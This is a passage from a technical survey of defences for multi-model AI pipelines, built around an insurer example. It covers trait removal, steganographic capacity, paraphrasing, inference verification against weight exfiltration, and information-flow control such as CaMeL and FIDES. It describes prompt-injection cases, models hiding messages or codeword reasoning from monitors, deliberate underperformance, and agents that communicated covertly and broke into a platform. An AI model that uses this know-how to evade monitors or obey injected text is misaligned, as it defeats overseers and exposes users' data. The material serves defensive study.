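The researchers tested removing the trait on ten tasks, including code, maths, news summaries and lists of names. For each task, they estimated the trait from the other nine and removed it from that task's update. In every task where they measured performance, some α of at most 1 removed the animal preference with almost no loss. All the tests used one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, and all the traits were animal preferences set by a system prompt.

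#### What STIFLE assumes

The proof assumes that the trait pushes every update in the same direction, and more consistently than any capability does. In the two-direction example, raising the trait's variance from 0.01 to 1 would make the estimate (1, 3), no better than the plain average. The proof also assumes that the trait's strength is uncorrelated with that of any capability across tasks, and that the task-specific parts of the updates roughly cancel in the average and vary independently of the rest.

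Egan and colleagues argue that it is mostly harmless if the first assumption fails, because a trait that passes inconsistently will not appear reliably in the student. This argument is less convincing for a backdoor, which can do harm even if it appears only after a rare trigger. They leave such conditional traits to future work.

STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait. The most consistent part of the updates could be something useful, such as a habit of answering clearly, so somebody has to examine the direction before removing it.

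To run STIFLE, the insurer would need A to write material for very different tasks, such as recipes, code and translations, and would have to fine-tune a copy of D's base model on each task's material. Claims letters alone would not be enough, because letters about dental, travel and car insurance require much the same skills, which might then look as consistent as the trait. With nine datasets, the proof allows for at most seven independent directions of shared capability. The insurer would have to repeat the work for B if B also shares D's base.

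Amjith and colleagues' "weight lens" needs only one trained student. It translates the changes in the student's weights into the words those changes make more likely, and it identified the trait of nearly every student across animals, colours, patterns, art styles and everyday objects. It will probably work best for traits that a single word can name. A tendency to favour the insurer in doubtful cases may be harder to recognise from a list of words, but the insurer can use the defences for known traits if it identifies the tendency.

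## Estimating and reducing the room for hidden messages

Subliminal learning needs no intent, but a model, or someone who controls the server it runs on, can also deliberately hide a message in ordinary-looking text. This is called steganography. In the insurer's pipeline, A could word its answer so that judge C can identify the writer, or so that an outsider who sees the letter learns the customer's diagnosis. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) notes that language models can already hide messages this way, but *NEST* (2026) found that the frontier models of early 2026 could not hide their reasoning while working through a problem.

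A designer who cannot rule out hidden messages can still estimate how much a text could hide, and then reduce that amount.

### The prisoners' problem

Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the open scientific study of the subject to a problem Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through a warden. If the warden sees anything in cipher, he will put them both in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the cipher in an innocent-looking letter. The warden knows their method but not the secret key they share. In the pipeline, A and C could be the prisoners, with the program that carries text between them as the warden.

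A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active one also changes them. Anderson describes American postal censors in the Second World War who rephrased telegrams in case the wording carried a hidden message. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined how safe the prisoners are. Let P<sub>C</sub> be the probabilities of ordinary texts and P<sub>S</sub> the probabilities of texts with something hidden in them. The measure is the relative entropy, or divergence, between the two:

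D = Σ<sub>x</sub> P<sub>C</sub>(x) log<sub>2</sub> [ P<sub>C</sub>(x) / P<sub>S</sub>(x) ]

D is zero only when each text is as likely in one case as in the other. The scheme is then perfectly secure, and the warden can only guess, however much computing power he has.

If D is small but not zero, the warden can detect hidden messages more reliably by observing more of the sender's output. Over n independent messages the divergence is nD, and Pinsker's inequality limits his advantage (correct-detection rate minus false-alarm rate) to √(nD ln 2 / 2). If D is 0.001 bits, the limit is about 2 percentage points for one message and 59 for a thousand. To keep the limit equally low, a sender that writes thousands of claims letters has to imitate ordinary text much more closely than one that writes a single letter.

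### How much a text can hide

Perfect security also limits the size of the message. Suppose the receiver always recovers the message M from the text X and the shared key. For any given key, different messages then need different texts, so the message cannot contain more information than the text:

H(M) ≤ H(X)

A perfectly secure sender's texts have the same probabilities as ordinary ones, so H(X) is the entropy of the model's ordinary output. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives this limit from Cachin's definition. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for language models and notes that existing schemes can come close to the limit.

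Suppose A's next token has an average entropy of 1 bit, given the prompt and the text so far. A 200-token answer then has room for at most 200 bits. This is plenty for most of the insurer's secrets, since naming one of two authors takes 1 bit and naming one of 100,000 diagnoses takes about 17 bits. If the insurer can see A's token probabilities, it can estimate the entropy by averaging −log<sub>2</sub> of each token's probability over a sample of answers.

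A sender can exceed the limit if its output does not have to look normal. For example, 200 tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 3,300 bits, but they would read as gibberish.

### What inspection can and cannot detect

No inspection of the text alone can detect a perfectly secure message. Rinberg and colleagues also cite a 2002 result that, if standard cryptography works, there is a scheme whose messages any practical detector flags hardly more often than innocent text. The scheme may need a great deal of computation. Passing inspection is therefore weak evidence that a letter hides nothing.

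Inspection still catches careless senders, since a filter can flag long strings of digits or text with unusually high perplexity (text that a language model predicts poorly). But *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden message can look entirely normal, and that strange wording can be a harmless result of training.

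*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) tested a perplexity-based score on 300 texts with hidden messages. The score averaged 1.65 for these texts and 1.34 for their paraphrases. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, but the paraphrase scored lower in only 63% of the pairs, so the score is of little use for judging a single text. The test also used paraphrases for comparison rather than the original texts, and paraphrasing may lower the score for reasons other than removing the hidden message.

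### Comparing two readers

Applying Cachin's definition requires knowing what ordinary text looks like. Nobody has a reliable sample of ordinary language model reasoning, because collecting one would mean already knowing which texts hide nothing. Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem by defining hidden content as information that one reader can use and another cannot.

Their test compares the intended receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both do the same task with and without the text:

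gain = score with the text − score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

For example, the insurer could ask C and a sentinel to guess which of four equally common diagnoses a customer has. Suppose seeing A's answer raises C's accuracy from 25% to 70%, but the sentinel's only from 25% to 30%. The gap is 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points, so C can extract information from the answer that the sentinel cannot. Both models read the same text, so the definition doesn't require a clean text for comparison. It also covers perfectly secure messages, as long as the receiver acts on them during the test.

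In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to use codewords in its reasoning about coin flips. A sentinel that could not decode the codewords missed 92% of the benefit that the model got from its own reasoning. When the same model served as both receiver and sentinel, the gap was about zero.

A poor choice of task can hide the gap. When the researchers used a cipher that scrambled words but left numbers alone, the sentinel could still use the reasoning to answer maths problems, but it could not tell whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. The receiver might also hide the gap by underperforming on purpose or saving the information for later. A weak sentinel can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden. In another experiment, a sentinel's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% once it rewrote the text in a format it was used to. That sentinel had trained on clean summaries,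 so a good estimate may require clean text even though the definition does not.

The insurer can run this test on messages from A to C because it controls both models, but it cannot use the test to check for hidden messages to an unknown outsider who reads the customer's letter.

Information can leak even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to signal a loan decision through the tone of a summary. An untrained model and the trained one both predicted the decision from the tone 88% of the time. The signal was therefore not steganographic by their definition, but it still reached the next stage. The insurer needs its ordinary probe to detect leaks that anybody can read.

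### What paraphrasing removes

The program between A and C can act as an active warden by having another model paraphrase each text. Shportko tested this against one scheme, in which every sentence carried one of eight symbols. A second model call identified the right symbol 95.7% of the time before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterwards. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

To convert accuracy into capacity, suppose that all q symbols are equally likely, that the receiver decodes a symbol correctly with probability f, and that every wrong symbol is equally likely. The receiver's remaining uncertainty then equals the upper bound in Fano's inequality, and subtracting it from log<sub>2</sub> q gives the capacity of this symmetric channel:

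C = log<sub>2</sub> q − h(f) − (1 − f) log<sub>2</sub>(q − 1)

For eight symbols, this gives

- before paraphrasing: 3 − 0.26 − 0.12 ≈ 2.6 bits per sentence
- after paraphrasing: 3 − 0.99 − 1.27 ≈ 0.7 bits per sentence

Uneven errors would leave at least this much room for hidden messages. In Shportko's test, the errors after paraphrasing leaned towards one symbol, so 0.7 is an underestimate.

Paraphrasing therefore slows this channel by a factor of about 3.6 without closing it. At these rates, a 10-bit message needs about 14 sentences instead of 4, plus some redundancy to correct errors. Shportko reports about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after, but these figures are not directly comparable with the rates above because they combine a message size per kilobyte with an accuracy per sentence. The models used for encoding, decoding and paraphrasing all came from one family,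 so other combinations may give different results.

#### Signals in the meaning

Paraphrasing cannot remove a signal carried by a message's meaning without changing that meaning. For example, if A mentions the right to appeal only when the customer has a certain diagnosis, every faithful paraphrase will keep that signal.

Anwar and colleagues studied six artificial channels in summaries of loan applications. A model learned to hide the applicant's nationality, which determined the decision, and to read it back. It predicted the decision perfectly from the original summaries, whereas the applicant's finances alone would have allowed about 70% accuracy. The researchers then tried two paraphrasing prompts, a mild one and one that asked for every possible hidden signal to be disrupted.

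| Where the signal lay | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first channel | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second channel | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first channel | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second channel | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first channel | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second channel | 100% | 100% |

The aggressive paraphraser also distorted facts. A model judge found that it preserved the content of 84% of the summaries, compared with 97% for the mild one. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. A program that only checked whether the numbers matched would miss this twelvefold error. On summaries with no hidden signal, aggressive paraphrasing reduced a reader's accuracy from 67% to 59% on applications that should have been rejected, probably because it softened the negative details.

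These results fit Anderson's more general analysis, in which an active warden can block a channel completely if he understands the communication at least as well as the prisoners do and the hidden part separates cleanly from the rest. Formatting often separates cleanly, but the choice of which facts to mention does not, so the warden can only reduce the capacity of a channel that uses that choice.

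A paraphraser can also reduce the steganographic gap without removing the message. Anwar and colleagues trained one to shrink the gap while keeping the receiver's answers the same, and it did so by making the codewords readable to the sentinel. This helps someone monitoring A, but C still receives the diagnosis.

If the insurer controls the weights of A, it can try further fine-tuning on ordinary examples. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models that had learned to hide messages. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and after 7,000 it was 50%, the same as guessing. The fine-tuning removed a code that the models had learned in training, but it would not stop a compromised server from choosing tokens itself.

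### Short fixed formats

The entropy limit suggests that allowing fewer possible outputs is a more dependable defence. A field with eight permitted values carries at most 3 bits, even if nobody can detect a message in it. The program itself has to rebuild the form with fixed spacing and field order, because those details could otherwise carry extra bits.

Forms suit the summary of the case but not the answers. The insurer can at least limit the length of the answers, since halving the number of tokens roughly halves the room for a perfectly secure message.

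### Re-running the generation

When a server generates text, a random seed determines which token it picks at each step. Somebody who knows the seed and has the same model can therefore check whether the server picked honestly. Rinberg and colleagues developed this method to stop an attacker on a compromised server from smuggling out the model's weights in its replies. It works as follows:

1. The system logs each prompt and reply with the seed.
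2. A separate, trusted server selects replies at random, so that the attacker cannot predict which ones it will check.
3. The trusted server runs the model once over the prompt and the whole reply, which gives the token probabilities at every position.
4. It applies the seed at each position and checks whether honest sampling could have produced the token in the reply.

The two runs do not match exactly, because rounding on graphics processors varies with the load. In the researchers' tests, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If a position has k acceptable tokens, the attacker can send at most log<sub>2</sub> k bits there without failing the check. A 200-token answer has about four such positions. If each has two acceptable tokens, the answer has room for about 4 bits, down from 200. An attacker might find prompts that leave more choices.

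For Qwen3 30B, the check reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the original amount. A 1-terabyte model that would otherwise take about a day to steal would take more than 200 days. The check protects a large secret much better than a small one, because an attacker can still use 4 bits to tell C who wrote an answer.

Checking a text is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, and the insurer only needs to check a sample. Access and trust are bigger obstacles than computing time. The insurer needs the model's weights, the same sampling settings, a log that nobody can alter and a second server that the attacker has not compromised. A customer of a hosted model would need the supplier's cooperation. The same kind of check can reveal whether a supplier is running a cheaper version of the model. *DiFR* (2025) reports almost perfect detection, within 300 tokens,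 of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

Re-running cannot detect a code that A itself has learned, because an honest server would produce the same tokens and the reply would pass. Limits on format and length apply whether A or the server is hiding the message.

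## Isolating data flows with labels and quarantined models

Limits on length and format reduce what a message can hide, while information-flow control acts earlier and controls whether a stage receives the data at all. The designer labels the data, and an ordinary program uses the labels to determine where the data and anything derived from it may go. The protection therefore does not depend on a model noticing a leak or following an instruction.

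### Denning's lattice

Access control limits who can open a file, but anyone who opens it can copy the contents into another file with looser permissions. To prevent this, Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every place that can hold information a label and defined a relation "X → Y", which means that information labelled X may move to a place labelled Y. A label can be static, staying the same whatever the place contains, or dynamic, changing with the contents.

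The simplest system has two labels, public and secret. Public information may flow into a secret file, but secret information may not flow into a public one. Permitted flows have to be transitive, meaning that if information may flow from X to Y and from Y to Z, it may also flow from X to Z, because two copies in a row have the same effect as a direct one. A program can therefore check each step separately, and any sequence of permitted steps is safe.

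When a program combines data labelled X and Y, the result takes their join, X ⊕ Y, the lowest label to which both may flow. A lower label would remove restrictions that one of the sources requires, and a higher one would add restrictions that neither requires. A finite, ordered set of labels with a lowest member and a join for every pair forms a lattice.

A single scale from public to secret would not work for the insurer. Models A and B may read the customer's record but not the reference answer, while judge C may read the reference answer but not the record, so the record and the answer would each have to rank above the other. Using sets as labels instead of levels solves this problem. In one of Denning's examples, the labels are combinations of "medical", "financial" and "criminal", and anything derived from both medical and financial records may flow only to places whose labels include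 both words.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use sets of permitted readers. Only someone who may read both sources may read what comes from them, so the join is the intersection:

readers(x ⊕ y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

These labels deal with confidentiality, the question of who may learn something. Integrity is a separate question, about who may have influenced it. Anyone who could write to either source could have affected the result, so for integrity the join is the union:

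writers(x ⊕ y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Many systems use only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and treat anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted. Data also needs a confidentiality label, because neither label determines the other. A public web page is open to everyone but untrusted, while the insurer's reference answer is trusted but closed to A and B.

### A forbidden flow in the insurer's pipeline

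The insurer could label its data like this:

| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Question | All stages | Untrusted, because the customer wrote it |
| Policy wording | All stages | Trusted |
| Customer's record | A, B, summariser | Trusted, if only staff can edit it |
| Reference answer | C | Trusted |

Suppose the summariser mentions the customer's diagnosis in its summary. The labels keep the summary from C as follows:

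1. The summariser reads the question, which every stage may read, and the record, which only A, B and the summariser may read. The intersection is A, B and the summariser.
2. The summariser writes the summary, and the program gives it that set of permitted readers.
3. The program prepares C's prompt, which has a static label with C as its only reader. It checks whether C is among the summary's permitted readers.
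4. C is not, so the program leaves the summary out and records the attempt.

The program would also block a summary that gave only the policy clause, because the label depends on what the summariser read, not on what it wrote. It would block the answers from A and B for the same reason. This keeps the record from C but leaves C with nothing to judge. To run the pipeline, the insurer has to release some of this text deliberately, which is called declassification.

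### Why labels keep rising

In an ordinary program, a tracker can establish that a total depends only on a price and a tax rate. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because anything in its context (the prompt and the conversation so far) may affect any word it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, concludes that the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

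A model's label can therefore only rise as the model reads more, which is known as label creep. If C somehow received both A's answer, which only A, B and the summariser may read, and the reference answer, which only C may read, the two sets of permitted readers would not overlap, so no stage could read C's verdict.

Integrity labels have the same problem. Once an agent has read an email from a stranger, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task success using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 attacks. Once an agent had read untrusted data, their policy blocked it from taking consequential actions such as payments. With GPT-4o, a basic agent's success rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on messaging tasks. Travel tasks were unaffected because the policy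 still allowed most of the tools they needed.

More precise tracking might help. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that finds which messages influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone, so that the new reply needs only their labels. The position paper suggests estimating how much each input affects the output, for example by removing the input and checking how the output changes. Until such methods are reliable, the practical remedy is to keep restricted data out of the context of the model that decides what to do.

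### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed such a separation as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A privileged model plans and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

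1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. It tells the privileged model only the name of the variable.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text and sends the request to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2, again without showing it to the privileged model.
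5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model never reads the email, so an instruction hidden there cannot change the plan. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories and the controller checks the choice before passing it to the privileged model.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Researchers later found another flaw. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the right plan but sends the document to the attacker.

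### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes this flaw by tracking the data as well as protecting the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For a reminder to Bob, the program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model extract an address and sends the reminder to it.
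2. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The extracted address inherits the tags of the email.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. It might send the reminder only if the address is one the user already trusts, and otherwise ask for approval.

The design also has a privacy benefit for the insurer, because the company that supplies the privileged model sees the request but not the data the tools return. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it can be a small model that runs on the user's own computer.

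Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading. Without the policies, separating the models does not protect data. When Garby reran CaMeL with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a 77% success rate. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (30%), although none of 629 attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks (61%).

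*MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that one reason for low scores was that the model wrote valid programs that stopped too early. In 5,581 attack cases, CaMeL was secure but failed to do the user's task, and in 4,706 of these it had made at most two tool calls. Few attacks succeeded in that test partly because CaMeL did too little to be exposed to them. Both tests come from developers of competing systems. CaMeL's results also depend heavily on how well the model writes programs.

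### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to hide less from the planning model. FIDES stores a tool's result in a variable only if showing the result would raise the label of the model's context. The model can still read trusted fields, such as an email's date, while the untrusted body stays hidden.

The planning model can use a hidden value in two ways without reading it. It can pass the variable to a tool, in which case the program fills in the value and checks the value's label against the tool's policy. It can also ask a quarantined model about the value. The quarantined model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, or schema. If neither is enough, the planning model can read the value itself, but this raises the planning model's label and restricts what it may do next.

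Suppose a user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. FIDES handles the request like this:

1. The planning model fetches the emails. Their contents are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in a variable.
2. The model asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The schema allows only yes or no.
3. The planning model opens the answer. If it is no, the task ends.
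4. If it is yes, the model asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants in the format the calendar uses. FIDES stores these details in a second variable.
5. The planning model creates the event with the second variable, whose contents it has never seen.

The decision to create the event now depends on an untrusted yes or no, which a strict policy would forbid. FIDES records each value's type along with its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could still add a false meeting to the calendar, but could not make the agent forward the user's mail.

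#### Results on AgentDojo

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when not under attack, averaged over the benchmark's four environments.

| Agent | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Hidden variables only | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% |

With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's, and 16 points higher with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery lowered the rate by 23.7 points with GPT-4o but only 6.3 with o1, which was better at using the variables. Costa and colleagues report only the 6.3-point drop in their summary, without mentioning that it applies to o1.

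FIDES looks best when compared with a basic agent under the same restrictions. Compared with an unprotected basic agent, FIDES with GPT-4o lost 34 points. Some of this loss was intentional, since several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

Hiding data alone did not stop every attack. With the checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, and 21 succeeded against FIDES because its planning model could open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. This count excludes a few attacks that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers judged harmless or permitted by the policy.

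The experiment is weaker evidence for keeping secrets from a model, because FIDES hid data only for being untrusted, not for being confidential. The experiment also ran without enforced output schemas, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most of the tasks, so it did not test restricting outputs to yes or no.

### Adoption and later designs

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature for Python. Developers can first run FIDES without blocking anything to see which actions the policy would have stopped. Once an agent reads untrusted text directly, the rest of the run remains untrusted unless the developer removes that text from the context.

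By default, the framework treats an unlabelled tool result as untrusted and public. This default helps guard against injected instructions but doesn't protect secrets. If a programmer forgot to label the tool that fetches customer records, the framework would treat the records as public. The insurer should change the default to private. It would also need its own reader labels, because the framework's confidentiality labels form a single scale.

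*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that comparisons with unprotected agents overstate the drawbacks of labels. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when an action might break the policy. The researchers built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia shows the planning model the labels and policies, and requires it to justify opening a variable. It can also ask a person to endorse data as trusted. For example, a user could endorse a list of ten jobs once instead of approving ten separate actions.

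With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES for the tasks it completed (19.2 against 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks. Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for releasing private data. The researchers left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

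Labels also have to last as long as the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system for agents that keep results between requests. The planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a program checks every data flow in the plan. The system stores each result with its label and shows later planning models only a description of the result. If the insurer kept notes on old claims this way, a note based on a customer's record would still be closed to C a year later.

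With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, the checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of this drop came from plans that passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. The checks reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 0.4% to zero, so most of the protection in this test came from planning before reading anything. Girrens and Wang point out that their attack was a weak test of instructions that stay inactive until a later request.

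### Losing labels between agents

A pipeline can lose its protection even if every agent in it uses labels correctly. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional data policies. A coordinator asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague named Julie. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

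The first two agents followed their original plans. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction. That agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. In multi-CaMeL, the receiving agent's planning model sees only the trusted instruction, and the data arrive as variables with their labels attached. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, so the 0.2% is weak evidence of how well separate CaMeLs would resist an attacker who knows about that gap. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest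 models.

The insurer could lose confidentiality labels in the same way. If a program pastes the summary into C's instructions as plain text, nothing shows that the text came from the customer's record. Each stage should therefore pass on labeled, structured data, and the program should reject unlabeled text.

### Hiding answers and authorship from a stage

CaMeL, FIDES and the later designs defend against injected instructions. They assume that the planning model is trustworthy and that an attacker controls some of the data it uses. The insurer wants to keep secrets from its own models, usually with no attacker involved, so only some of the designs' guarantees apply.

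The most useful guarantee is that restricted data cannot enter a stage through any route the program checks. If only C may read the reference answer, the program will block it from prompts for A and B. It will also block C's notes, because C wrote them after reading the reference answer. This works even if the notes paraphrase the answer so well that no text filter would detect it.

To get this guarantee from FIDES, the insurer would have to check labels at a different point. FIDES checks them before tool calls but treats sending text to a model as harmless. In Microsoft's example, an agent may read a file of passwords, and the framework intervenes only when the agent tries to post them publicly. The insurer's rule for the record applies earlier, to what enters C's prompt. Costa and colleagues note that the program can check model calls too. The insurer would also have to hide confidential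 data, even when it is trusted.

Labels cannot control a route that bypasses the program. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the OpenAI agents that communicated through shared storage did so through a service for installing software. The service also made internet requests for them, which helped them break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Labels also don't help when A has memorised a reference answer in training.

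Authorship is harder to hide because the wording of an answer also depends on who wrote it, so keeping the author's name from C with a label is not enough. The insurer could apply the author's label to the wording as well, but then C could not read any answers. Otherwise, C receives the style along with the answer, because a label determines whether C receives a text and does not change what the text contains.

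A test in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) shows the same limit with content instead of style. The paper's system, TACIT, controls data flows with a programming language's type system and completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. In the test, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, so the user saw the attacker's recommendation. This didn't violate the policy, which allowed the user to see public reviews.

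The same problem arises with student D. A label could keep A's answers out of D's training file, but it could not remove A's traits from the answers. Paraphrasing the answers would not lower their label either, because the program cannot detect whether the paraphrase has removed the style or the trait. Someone has to decide whether to release the paraphrases based on evidence from outside the label system, such as an authorship probe or a comparison between students.

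## Releasing information on purpose, and the leaks that labels miss

The labels block even a harmless summary, so the insurer has to declassify some text before judge C can do any work. A carelessly written declassification rule can release more than the insurer intends, and some information bypasses the release step.

### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify release rules by what information leaves, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule that covers only one of these is easy to get around. Suppose a shop may log four digits of a card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits needs only four purchases to collect all sixteen. For the summary, the insurer could write:

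| Question | The insurer's rule |
|---|---|
| What | The policy clause, the claim date and one of eight reasons for the refusal |
| Who | The insurer's own program, which neither the customer nor a model can instruct to release more |
| Where | One step between the summariser and C |
| When | Once per claim, after the refusal is final |

The first rule can be made into an exact test by requiring noninterference with the permitted facts held fixed. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a system that may reveal only whether a number is odd or even. Any two odd numbers must then produce the same output, and so must any two even ones. Likewise, C should receive the same summary for any two records with the same clause, date and reason. If the summaries vary randomly, each possible summary should be equally likely for both records.

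The test also shows that releasing a coded diagnosis can be equivalent to releasing the diagnosis itself. If every diagnosis has its own code, two records with different diagnoses never count as the same. For this reason, one formal definition accepts a program that is allowed to release only a password's hash but releases the password too.

The "who" rule matters because the summariser reads a question written by the customer. A request to "include my full history" should not add anything to the summary. Robust declassification is the condition that someone who can interfere with the system learns no more than someone who only watches it.

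*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a strict form of release for software that runs agents. For some sensitive messages, a person approves one exact text for one recipient. The approval also names the sending agent and the versions of the source data, and it expires once the message is sent. The source data keep their labels, so the next message needs a new approval. This would suit the few claims that do not fit the insurer's form, but it would be slow for thousands of routine ones. It also can't stop the recipient from forwarding the text.

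### Counting bits over every call

A choice among n options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> n bits, whatever the model intends:

| Output | Possible outputs | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight reasons | 8 | 3 bits |
| 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000<sup>20</sup> | 312 bits |

Ordinary prose carries far less, but a program that accepts any text cannot rely on receiving it.

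Each field adds to the information a form can carry. If the summariser chooses among 8 reasons, 64 clauses and 365 dates, it has 186,880 possible outputs, or about 17.5 bits, which is enough to identify one of 100,000 diagnoses. If the program instead copies the clause and date from the record, the summariser chooses only the reason and controls 3 of those bits.

The information released by separate calls adds up in the same way. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible combinations, so they can identify one value in a million. The first question might be whether a customer number is above 500,000, and each later question halves the remaining range. A program that approves each answer because one answer carries only one bit would end up releasing the whole number. The insurer should therefore keep one budget per customer, count every call and rerun against it, and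 send the case to staff when the budget runs out.

Birgisson and Sabelfeld's *Multi-run security* defines such a budget for secrets whose values are all equally likely. A program is k-bit secure if an attacker who tries every possible input can reach at most 2<sup>k</sup> different conclusions about the secret. A program that reports only whether a secret number is zero is 1-bit secure however often it runs, but one that compares the number with a value the attacker chooses will eventually reveal it completely. The definition assumes that the same inputs always give the same result, whereas a language model may reveal something new each time it repeats a task.

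### Information in a branch not taken

A bit budget covers only what passes through the release step. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, such as copying a value, from implicit flows, in which a secret determines whether an instruction runs. For example, if b starts at 1 and a program runs "if a is 0, set b to 0", anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if b never changed.

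Fenton described the classic example of this problem in 1974. The version below comes from Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*. Suppose the secret x is true if a customer has cancer. Two public variables, y and z, both start as true, and the program does the following:

1. If x is true, set y to false.
2. If y is true, set z to false.
3. Output z.

A simple monitor labels a variable secret whenever the program changes it under a condition that depends on secret data.

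| After | x is false | x is true |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | y is true, public | y is false, secret |
| Step 2 | z is false, public | z is true, public |
| Output | false, public | true, public |

The output z always equals the secret x, but its label is always public. When x is true, the monitor labels y secret, but the program never changes z, so z stays public. When x is false, the program never changes y, so the monitor does not label y or the decision that depends on it secret. To catch the leak, the monitor would have to account for what the program would have done with the other value of x.

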